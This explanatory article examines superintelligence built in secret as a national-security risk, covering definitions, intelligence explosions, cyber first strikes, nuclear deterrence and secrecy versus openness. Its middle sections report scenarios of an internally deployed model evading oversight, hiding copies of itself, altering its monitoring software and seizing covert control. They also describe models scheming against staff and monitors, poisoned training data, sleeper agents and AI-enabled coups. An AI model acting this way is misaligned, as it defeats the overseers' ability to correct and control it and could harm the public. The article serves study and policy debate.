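# Superintelligence built in secret as a national-security risk

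## What is meant by superintelligence, and by building it in secret?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build one, and since about 2024 people in and around the US government have discussed the prospect in terms of an arms race. A narrower fear has also emerged, which is that a company or state might build one first and tell nobody, so that everyone else would learn of it from its effects. Judging that fear requires clear definitions, because "superintelligence" and "secret" each have more than one meaning, and people switch between them without noticing.

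### What counts as superintelligence

Most later writers have kept the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998): an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, defines it in nearly the same way. American strategists writing since 2025 tend to define it more plainly as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, without specifying which humans. For national security, the comparison has to be with the best humans, since any large state already employs them.

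Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower bar than superintelligence. An AGI would do most intellectual work about as well as a competent person and could take over any job that people do from a laptop. That would upend the economy, but governments can already hire people for those jobs. They can't hire anyone who out-thinks every physicist and every general at once, as a superintelligence would. A system that is superhuman in only one field isn't a superintelligence either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does what no biologist could do by hand, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. The frontier models of late 2026 are general in scope, ahead of all humans in certain fields and behind competent professionals in others, so people can reasonably disagree about how close they are to superintelligence.

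A data centre running a hundred thousand copies of a human-level model, all dividing up the work and communicating at machine speed, is a borderline case of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can, because they aren't intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But the definition allows any kind of hardware, including a group of networked computers. Bostrom's 2014 book counts something like this data centre as "collective" superintelligence, alongside a "speed" form that thinks as people do but much faster and a "quality" form that thinks better. The collective form needs a great many chips running all the time, which are harder to hide than a clever piece of software.

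### Washington's other "super intelligence"

Since the autumn of 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, much weaker meaning, which includes even spam filters. On 29 September, Donald Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". As Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the new term keeps US law's existing definition of AI: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

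The change is also uneven. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists exemptions for old rules, contracts and grants, and reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Giella found departments using both terms on the same web page. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that meet or come close to the older, stricter definition. The president's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register in June, still had "Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

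Specialists were already using the term, as Croxton pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) a week before the order, so the new label can be misread. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a task force on AI in general (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...*, 2026). A reader who knows only the older meaning could take the name as an admission that the government has a superintelligence to guard. By contrast, the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026) concerns one type of AI and uses the word in something like Bostrom's sense. Anyone searching federal documents for signs of a secret superintelligence now has to check each time which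 meaning the official intended.

### From chips to an intelligence explosion

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Engineers begin with random weights and run trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) through the model. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions slightly. In a later stage, the engineers set problems with checkable answers, such as code that has to run, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Training takes months and produces a file that the developer, or a thief, can copy onto a handful of disks. To use the model, the developer loads the file onto chips. It can run as many copies as its chips can hold,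 and each copy can work on a different job.

Compute is the computing power that all this consumes. Because chips differ, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the arithmetic common in training. A newer chip that works two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100e. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e and runs them for 100 days (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) at 40 percent of their top speed. The total is

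10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations,

more than ten times what outside analysts think OpenAI spent on training GPT-4 in 2022.

When training ends, those chips are free for other work. By the usual rule of thumb, basic training takes about six operations per weight for each token, while generating a token afterwards takes about two. In theory, the same cluster could therefore generate three times as much text in the next 100 days as the model was trained on. The actual output is lower because chips run less efficiently when generating text. Still, a developer that finishes a new model can almost immediately run a very large number of copies, even if it has no customers.

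*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Every new model is deployed internally for a time, if only for testing. Stix and colleagues expect that a growing number of systems will be used only inside the company and never released.

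The most valuable job for such a model is AI research, because researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource. Copies of the model write the code, run the experiments and propose the next ones. Some experiments lead to cheaper or better training methods, which the developer uses to make a stronger model that then takes over the research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called the runaway version of this loop an "intelligence explosion".

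Whether the loop runs away depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. With a fixed stock of chips and AI systems doing all the research, progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research effort to date more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, because each round then takes less time than the one before. If efficiency less than doubles, progress continues but each round takes longer. Experiments also need chips, so a shortage may hold back even brilliant AI researchers. Nobody has settled how these factors balance, but people building the systems take the possibility of acceleration seriously. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote, in a passage that Giella quotes, that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

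A fast loop would also widen the gap between the models a developer has and those it sells. The developer could go through two or three generations of models between product launches, while outsiders would still judge the company by its latest product.

### Degrees of secrecy, and secrecy from whom

An unreleased model is one that its developer has built but not made available to the public, though the public may know a lot about it. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and published samples of its writing and a smaller version, but held back the full model until November because it worried about misuse.

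An undisclosed model is an unreleased model whose existence or main abilities the developer has kept from the public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. For about seven months, the company was testing a model well ahead of anything on the market, including the weaker model behind ChatGPT. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023 and confirmed this only after the announcement. This was ordinary commercial secrecy, since companies rarely talk about products they are still testing. Security specialists worry about the stronger case, in which the developer has not described the model to any government either.

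A covert project goes further, because someone actively hides or denies the work. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which the United States concealed from its own public until August 1945, though not from Soviet spies. No covert AI project has been confirmed. The difference between silence and concealment matters because a regulator with the right legal powers can find out about an undisclosed model by asking, but the people running a covert project will lie, so someone has to detect it by other means.

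It matters just as much who the project is hidden from. It could be the public, the developer's own government, or rival states, and a project hidden from one may be known to another. A state might run a project that a few of its officials know about but its citizens don't. A company might hide its best model from the public and its own government, then lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service, leaving the rival state better informed than the company's own government. The harm is different in each case. Citizens can't object to a project they don't know about, their government can't prepare for it, and a rival state may be taken by surprise or guess wrong about it.

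### How the worry took shape

Bostrom's 2014 book treated superintelligence as a security question, mainly in a chapter on "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder overrule all rivals. The argument depends on how quickly AI advances from human level to far beyond it. If that takes decades, several projects will probably get there at about the same time, copying ideas and poaching staff along the way. If it takes days or weeks, the front runner may well finish before the next project has begun, and a head start of a few months would be enough. Bostrom thought governments might watch for a project close to success and take over any on their own soil. But he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking, presumably because hardly anyone in them thought superintelligence was near.

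Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added dates to the argument in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, existing trends imply AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later, which would give whoever holds them a decisive military advantage. An intelligence explosion of the kind described above would take place during that year. Aschenbrenner, however, was alarmed by too little secrecy. He argued that American safety efforts would achieve almost nothing if a rival could steal the weights, so he called for security that only a government can provide.

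In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is in effect superintelligence. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the commission asked for money and priority in government procurement, and said little about secrecy.

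Secrecy became central to the discussion in April 2025, when the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would require. It treats the race with China as already under way and Chinese labs as serious contenders even without espionage. It also dwells on how a superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that the usual checks and balances weren't designed for, a problem that earlier calls for a government effort had mostly skipped. It proposes something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could control the system alone. Stix and colleagues raised the same concern about private companies, where power might build up without outsiders being able to see it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published an essay arguing against training such systems in secret at all.

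## Why would a superintelligence built in secret threaten national security?

The case for worrying joins a claim about what a superintelligence could do to a claim about what secrecy does to everyone else. It has four premises:

1. A superintelligence would give its holder the abilities that states guard most closely: breaking codes, attacking computer networks, designing weapons and planning strategy.
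2. It could supply those abilities faster than anyone else could respond.
3. While the system stays hidden, nobody outside can prepare for it, inspect it or bargain over it.
4. Some of the harm would be permanent.

If all four premises are true, a secret superintelligence would be among the gravest threats a country could face, whoever built it. Only premise 3 is about secrecy. The other three would be just as true or false of a system that everyone knew about, and most people who debate them assume that kind of system.

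Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee the think tank RAND's list of dangers. AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power between states, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, or become an independent actor that nobody controls. The race to build it might also start a war. Mitre opened by asking what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could match a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. That question is hard even when the company announces the model, and if the project were secret, the government would face the same problem without knowing it.

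### A rival gets there first

A state whose best model had taken over most of its AI research could, over several months, build systems well ahead of everyone else's and tell nobody. It could then set a few hundred thousand copies to work finding flaws in a rival's computer networks, in everything from power stations to air-defence radars, and save the flaws to use all at once. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", after the nuclear strategists' term for an attack that destroys an enemy's weapons before the enemy can launch them. The rival would lose its communications and much of its ability to see what was going on, and the attacker could then present it with a list of demands.

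A cyberattack is the most likely first move because it needs no factories. A model that writes software well can also find mistakes in it, and the attacker can practise on the same commercial programs that the target uses. Better code-breaking would also help. Many ciphers rely on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and AI systems found new results in cryptography in 2026.

Weapons would take longer, but perhaps not as long as military planners assume. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century. The US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines rely on staying hidden to deter an attack. The last of them would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but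 the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected for the end of that submarine's working life.

A superintelligence built in secret could eventually give its builder what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is a very high bar. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his original wording, "complete world domination", and notes that people who favour racing usually choose milder words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two outcomes that the milder words can obscure. In one, a state gains a monopoly on power because it can neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. In the other, those forces still work, but the state wins every contest below the nuclear threshold.

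Having the best AI also doesn't guarantee either kind of dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, lists seven hurdles an American national project would face in trying to control AI development worldwide. One is turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. Others include keeping the lead, avoiding war and keeping control of the system.

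### The system gets away from its makers

The other two routes begin inside the developer, before it has a product to sell. Safety testing has traditionally come just before release, which makes sense for cars and toys because the customer bears most of the risk. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the testing nonprofit METR, argued that powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which requires precautions in the laboratory long before anyone outside receives a sample. Before release tests begin, thieves could steal a model, employees could misuse it, or a model used inside the company could start pursuing its own goals.

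Stix and colleagues describe a scenario for the last of these. A developer gives its best model the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developer gives it harder work, more chips and less supervision. Ethics reviews then delay its experiments, lawyers raise objections, and people try to change its goal. The model quietly works around one of these obstacles, the research speeds up, and training rewards the result, which makes the model a little more likely to do so again. After many rounds, it has learned to gather resources, avoid oversight and protect its goal from interference, because training rewarded each of these habits.

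By this stage the model might have hidden copies of itself in the company's data centres, or altered the software meant to monitor it. It is also designing its successor. In the worst scenario Stix and colleagues describe, the model gains covert control of the company and then mounts cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The government would learn of the system's existence and the attack at about the same time.

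A system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended, and it is scheming if it covertly pursues its own goals. Experimenters have seen clumsy scheming in controlled tests of frontier models. For a superintelligence to scheme undetected, the behaviour would have to survive repeated retraining, and the model would have to deceive both the staff and any other models monitoring it. Stix and colleagues point out that a consistent schemer would, by definition, be hard to detect, so a lack of observed scheming can't count as evidence against it. Evidence for it has to come from experiments designed to provoke scheming, which have so far tested systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

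Secrecy makes this route more dangerous because fewer people see how the model behaves. Millions of users will find odd behaviour that a few hundred employees miss. A company racing to stay ahead also has reason to replace each research model as soon as a better one is ready, which leaves little time to study any of them.

### A few insiders take power

A coup usually needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse. In an April 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI project could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse with an AI workforce loyal to one person.

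Stix and colleagues, who draw on that report, imagine an executive who gives a small circle of trusted researchers unrestricted access to the company's next model. Fear of leaks gives the executive a respectable reason to keep the circle small. The group may start with no bad intentions and gradually find more uses for a system that can plan, persuade and spot people's weaknesses. The model would do most of the work that, in an ordinary corporate scandal, is done by subordinates who leave a paper trail.

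The group could then take over a state in several ways. It could plant hidden loyalties in AI systems that the army has bought, or find systems that will follow illegal orders because their designers specified them badly. It could hack into automated weapons. It could develop new weapons in secret, or build an industrial lead and convert it into military force. It could also use the model to confuse and delay anyone who might organise resistance.

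A few words can easily change how a model behaves. Developers give a chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, which it reads before each conversation. Stix and colleagues note that at one point in early 2025, the instructions for Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as an xAI engineer seemed to confirm. Outsiders could discover this by asking Grok questions because it was a public product, but they could not have questioned a model that only the executive's circle was allowed to use.

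A company that secretly built a superintelligence would struggle to stage a coup for now, because most armed forces still consist of people. It would have to win over, trick or replace a great many of them, which becomes easier only as armies hand more of their work to machines. A president or general running a secret government project would already have legal authority and an army. A state project may therefore be the more dangerous setting for a coup, even though most public discussion is about companies.

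### Would it defeat a nuclear deterrent?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI system is likely to let one nuclear power dominate another. The dominant power would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack or stop everything the rival fired back. Fearon uses "AGI" to cover everything up to superintelligence, so his argument applies to superintelligence too.

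An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to find and destroy every submarine, truck-mounted launcher and buried warhead at about the same time. This would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Suppose the plan had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, with no backups. The chance that every step worked would be 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent, and failure could mean losing several cities. Even the 99.9 percent would be a guess, because no such attack has ever happened, and greater intelligence can't make up for the missing data.

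The defender also has cheap ways to make its arsenal harder to disable, such as building decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal. Even with a perfect missile shield, a country that can't stop drug smuggling might not be able to stop someone from smuggling in a small bomb.

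Fearon compares war between non-nuclear states to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than a tenth of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons let it compete in such a crisis, so nobody invades it. By the same logic, a country that became enormously rich through AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

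This strong argument should lower anyone's estimate of how likely world domination is, but it has limits, some of which Fearon acknowledges. Fearon has no answer to the possibility that an AI system could brainwash or blackmail the people in a nuclear chain of command, but considers it fanciful. Fearon also accepts that a state might find all of its enemy's computer intrusions while disabling the enemy's command networks, which could greatly help the state's conventional forces for a time. And most countries have no nuclear weapons, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that an ally has promised to protect them.

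Secrecy further weakens Fearon's argument. Fearon expects a threatened state to improve its defences as its rival's weapons improve, as states did in the Cold War, but a state can't respond to a threat it hasn't noticed. Decoys, further isolation from networks and submarines in lakes all take time to arrange, and a government needs a reason to pay for them. The submarines already at sea don't depend on a new warning, though, so even a surprise attacker would face much of the problem Fearon describes.

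A long RAND strategy paper lists decisive strategic advantage as one of five main uncertainties about the path to superintelligence, according to a summary by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Premise 1 is better supported as a claim about cyberattack and about weaker states than as a claim that one superpower could subdue another.

### How quickly would a lead turn into power?

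Premise 2 relies on AI speeding up AI research, and Stix and colleagues give a simple calculation of what that might mean. They take algorithmic efficiency to be improving threefold a year, so that a year from now the same result would need a third of the compute. Suppose AI researchers raise the yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold. The time *t*, in years, that it now takes to make a normal year's progress is given by

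9<sup>*t*</sup> = 3, so *t* = ½.

If a normal year of work brings a threefold gain, a developer that does a year's work in six months would make a ninefold gain in twelve months. Had it begun level with its rivals, it would then be ahead by a factor of three, or one normal year of progress. That lead would be valuable, but far smaller than the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, to which Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation's sole possession of superintelligence. To get anything like that advantage, the developer would need an intelligence explosion.

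Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that this would transform the world as quickly as many people in the industry expect. They think AI will change society profoundly and that its abilities will keep improving fast, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier models carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The experiment tested only 2026 models, and many questions in AI research do have checkable answers, such as whether a new training method gets better predictions from the same compute. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that AI research will soon be fully automated.

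Their main objection, which would apply even to a system that could do the whole job, is that discoveries have to pass through organisations before they change anything. A new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay with a similar argument, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it. Armies are no quicker than hospitals to put new technology to use. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the services absorb it. For similar reasons, RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest with China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, while many officials see it as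 a sprint to build AGI first.

The best reply is that these delays don't affect everyone equally. A hospital has to convince doctors and regulators before it changes how it works, but a developer using its own model for its own research has to convince hardly anyone, and an attacker doesn't need its victims to adopt anything. The delays would slow a secret drone army, which needs factories, suppliers and trained crews, much more than a secret cyberweapon. They would also slow defence, because thousands of separate organisations would have to repair their systems after one attacker had learned to break into them. So although slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would remake the economy in a year, it is only a weak reason to doubt that it would do a great deal of damage in a week.

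A related objection is that leads in AI don't last. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known model to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well and could be downloaded by anyone. If a superintelligence's lead were equally short, its owner might not have time to build anything decisive. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly predicts that in the contest between hiding weapons and finding them, advances by one side would soon prompt countermeasures by the other.

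DeepSeek, however, knew that o1 existed and roughly what it did. That knowledge helps a competitor a lot because it shows which line of research will succeed, and a developer that hides its results keeps it from everyone else. The value of a lead also depends on how fast the project is moving. If a hidden project moves ten times as fast as its rivals, it does more in four months than they do in three years. But several companies are pursuing the same ideas with similar chips, and whatever lets one of them automate research will probably occur to the others before long. A lead of a few months is plausible. Whether that would be enough depends on how much an intelligence explosion would accelerate research.

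### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the most powerful weapon ever made, and it didn't take over the world. Dialogue Review recounts serious discussion at the time of building up the arsenal and then threatening, or if necessary carrying out, a nuclear first strike, but the United States never did so. The bomb didn't make the Soviet Union obedient either. Stalin tightened control over Eastern Europe and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin.

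There were practical reasons for this. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, few of them ready for use, and slow aircraft would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters. A dozen Hiroshima-type bombs would have killed enormous numbers of people without stopping the Red Army from occupying Western Europe. By contrast, the owner of a superintelligence could run as many copies as the available chips allowed on the day it was finished.

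American leaders also chose not to use their nuclear advantage, and nobody can be sure that another government or a company would show the same restraint. The monopoly was not a secret after Hiroshima, either. Stalin had learned of the project from spies and ordered a crash programme within weeks of the bombing. A rival that had heard nothing would have started later. The history therefore can't show that a hidden superintelligence would be harmless. It does show that many things have to go right, including production, delivery and the will to act, before even a powerful invention gives its owner control over others.

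### What outsiders lose while it stays hidden

Washington found out about the Soviet test because weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust, and some senior officials refused to believe it until they saw further evidence. The Modern War Institute points out that a superintelligence would probably give off nothing comparable for a rival to collect. Stix and colleagues make the same point about companies, whose progress might produce no "externally visible warning shots", such as a sudden burst of construction, if it came mostly from better software. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that knowledge of new models' strengths and weaknesses is held mainly by the frontier developers themselves.

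Just knowing that something is possible can help people defend against it. METR gives the example of a model that can produce a convincing photograph of anything. People who don't know that such a model exists will go on believing photographs they might otherwise have doubted. A bank that knows AI can imitate a customer's voice can stop accepting voices as proof of identity. Bargaining requires more knowledge, since a government can't demand inspections, limits or a share of control over a project it has never heard of.

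Premise 3 is too strong as it stands, though, because some preparation works against any attacker. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled forces. Spare communications networks and stocks of vaccine ingredients would be useful even if nobody ever found the secret project. Hiding the project still prevents others from preparing for the particular thing it has built.

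Secrecy also limits the side that keeps the secret. A weapon nobody knows about can't frighten anyone, so its owner has to reveal it before making threats. Until then, the owner can benefit from it only by using it without warning. A hidden superintelligence would therefore be more useful for surprise attack than for coercion, and surprise attack is worse for everyone else.

A rival's belief in a secret project can do harm even if the project doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A government might attack first because it mistakenly believed its enemy was about to gain an overwhelming weapon. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. If they are right, secrecy threatens national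 security even before any developer has an extraordinary capability to hide.

### What could not be repaired

Much of the damage in these scenarios would be reversible. Engineers can rebuild a hacked network, and Fearon notes that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would probably disable them only temporarily. An attacker who wanted a lasting result would have to immediately launch missiles or overthrow the government, and would then face all the difficulties of a disarming strike.

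Other harms have no obvious remedy. Nobody can recall an engineered disease once it is spreading. METR notes that a developer can stop using or selling a model at any time, but that the finished weights remain a danger because somebody may steal them. If an escaped system copied itself onto thousands of computers, its developer might never be sure it had found every copy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo helped to write, repeats the group's earlier prediction that the present race will end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group takes a fast intelligence explosion seriously, so people who expect slower progress have less reason to accept its forecast.

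A dictatorship built on AI could also outlast the ordinary kind. Dictators have fallen because their guards changed sides or because soldiers wouldn't fire on a crowd. Machines built to obey one person wouldn't switch sides or refuse to fire. Before the takeover, however, the plotters would depend on engineers, suppliers and officials who could refuse to help if they learned what was going on. The plot is therefore most vulnerable at that stage, and publicity might be enough to stop it.

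## Is secrecy more dangerous than openness?

Disclosing a developer's best models might stop a plot, but it can also help thieves and spur on rivals, so there are good arguments for secrecy. The risk depends largely on what the developer discloses. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run it, and publishing the training methods helps competitors build something similar. Test scores show what the model can do without giving outsiders the model itself. A safety case, which sets out the developer's reasons for thinking the model is safe, reveals even less.

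In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and a project's goals would probably do good. He was more worried about openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities, because it could narrow the gaps between competitors. A team with close rivals risks being overtaken if it takes precautions that slow it down.

### Too few people checking

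Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He expects a leading company to build an AI system as good as the best humans at every job, then hide it for some months while it does the company's research and helps build a stronger system. The company's leaders would keep it secret because they feared a public backlash, competitors working harder to catch up, and a government that might shut them down. Only management, security staff and a few teams in a sealed-off part of the company would know.

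On this forecast, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. An even smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Some of the decisions would be very hard, such as whether the system should obey the company's leaders even if they are abusing it or report them, and whether the army or the company's lawyers may use it. Researchers might also think of a redesign that would let them read the system's reasoning, but would take months and produce a weaker model. A group afraid of falling behind could easily persuade itself to reject the redesign, and nobody outside would be there to object.

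Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and decided the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects arguments with equally high stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because no known laws predict which goals a model will have after a given course of training.

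A scheming model would try to hide its flaws, so it matters how many people are looking for them. Kokotajlo guesses that opening the project would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search. The upper end seems high, since an academic with occasional access to a model will find less than an employee who works on it every day. But if only a few dozen people are looking, a small number of outsiders could double the effort.

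Kokotajlo's other objection is that even if the system behaved perfectly, the people in charge of it would have more power than anyone has ever had. He used to think abuse could be prevented by making sure good people built the system first, but he now thinks they would be tempted too. They might, for instance, ask the system how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made while building it.

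Telling the president in confidence might make this worse. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower would naturally be alarmed and might order the company to stop. But if the company has already briefed the president and asked for help against Chinese spies, the president is more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak the secret.

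### What a thief could take

The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights. By 2025, training a frontier model cost close to a billion dollars and took chips that the United States was trying to keep out of China. Stealing the weights would avoid both the expense and the need for those training chips. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a thief who waits for a model's release will always be months behind, and that catching up requires stealing the model the developer is still using internally. If that model could do AI research, China might get more out of it than its American owner, because China has more spare electricity and builds faster.

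The developers' security record isn't reassuring. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design their models. In July 2025 a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A RAND team has defined five levels of protection, from SL1, which keeps out amateurs, to SL5, which should keep out the world's best intelligence services. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, as matching SL2.

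Reaching SL5 would be extremely difficult. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, attackers at that level are organisations with more than a thousand staff, who can work on one target for years. They could hack the network, recruit employees, tamper with hardware before it arrived, and measure a building's power use and radio emissions for clues about the models inside. Defenders would need armed guards, computers with no connection to the outside world, and a ban on phones. They would also have to vet their researchers, and by one count almost half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says the strictest rules need to apply only to small groups, because most people at an AI company never have to read the weights of its best model.

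Releasing a model creates another way to copy it. In distillation, a competitor collects many of the model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek made R1 by distilling o1. Nevo contrasts this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a key can sign 100 million messages without being exposed. AI developers have no comparable assurance for a model that answers questions from the public. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so keeping it in-house protects it from this kind of copying.

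All this is a good reason to guard the weights, but a much weaker reason to hide the model's existence. Spies can learn from an announcement where to concentrate their efforts, but the best intelligence services are presumably watching the leading developers already. *The Hidden AI Frontier* calls for more security and more disclosure, at least to the government, which it describes as "flying blind" about internal models. It also proposes letting security companies use the new model in the months before release, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get anything similar.

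An intruder could also alter the model instead of stealing it. In 2023, researchers changed a model's behavior by adding as few as 100 corrupted examples to its training data. In 2024, others built "sleeper agents", models that passed every safety test and misbehaved only when given a particular trigger. If saboteurs did this to a model that helps train its successors, every later generation could inherit the fault. Strict security would make sabotage harder, but a secret project would have fewer people who could notice it.

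### Would an announcement start a race?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to protect its secrets partly because a lead would give it more time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could slow down at the most dangerous moment and use the extra months to make its systems safe. No one would have those months if rivals learned everything at once. Gladstone AI's plan for a national project likewise treats protection against Chinese espionage as a basic requirement.

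Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China stands by while the United States pulls ahead, and if the American government cares enough about safety to slow down when it could be winning. Rendall and colleagues see little such concern in the Trump administration. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a would-be dictator at home.

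Kokotajlo once opposed openness for a similar reason. He thought that announcing each milestone would make rivals race harder, and that whoever cut the most corners would win. He changed his mind because he now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public is not told. Stalin, for example, knew about the Manhattan Project while it was still being kept secret from Congress.

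Both of these beliefs are open to question. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least publicly, that China is racing for superintelligence. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports, which would be odd in an all-out race. They also warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting it already is. If they are right, a dramatic announcement from an American company could still do a lot of harm.

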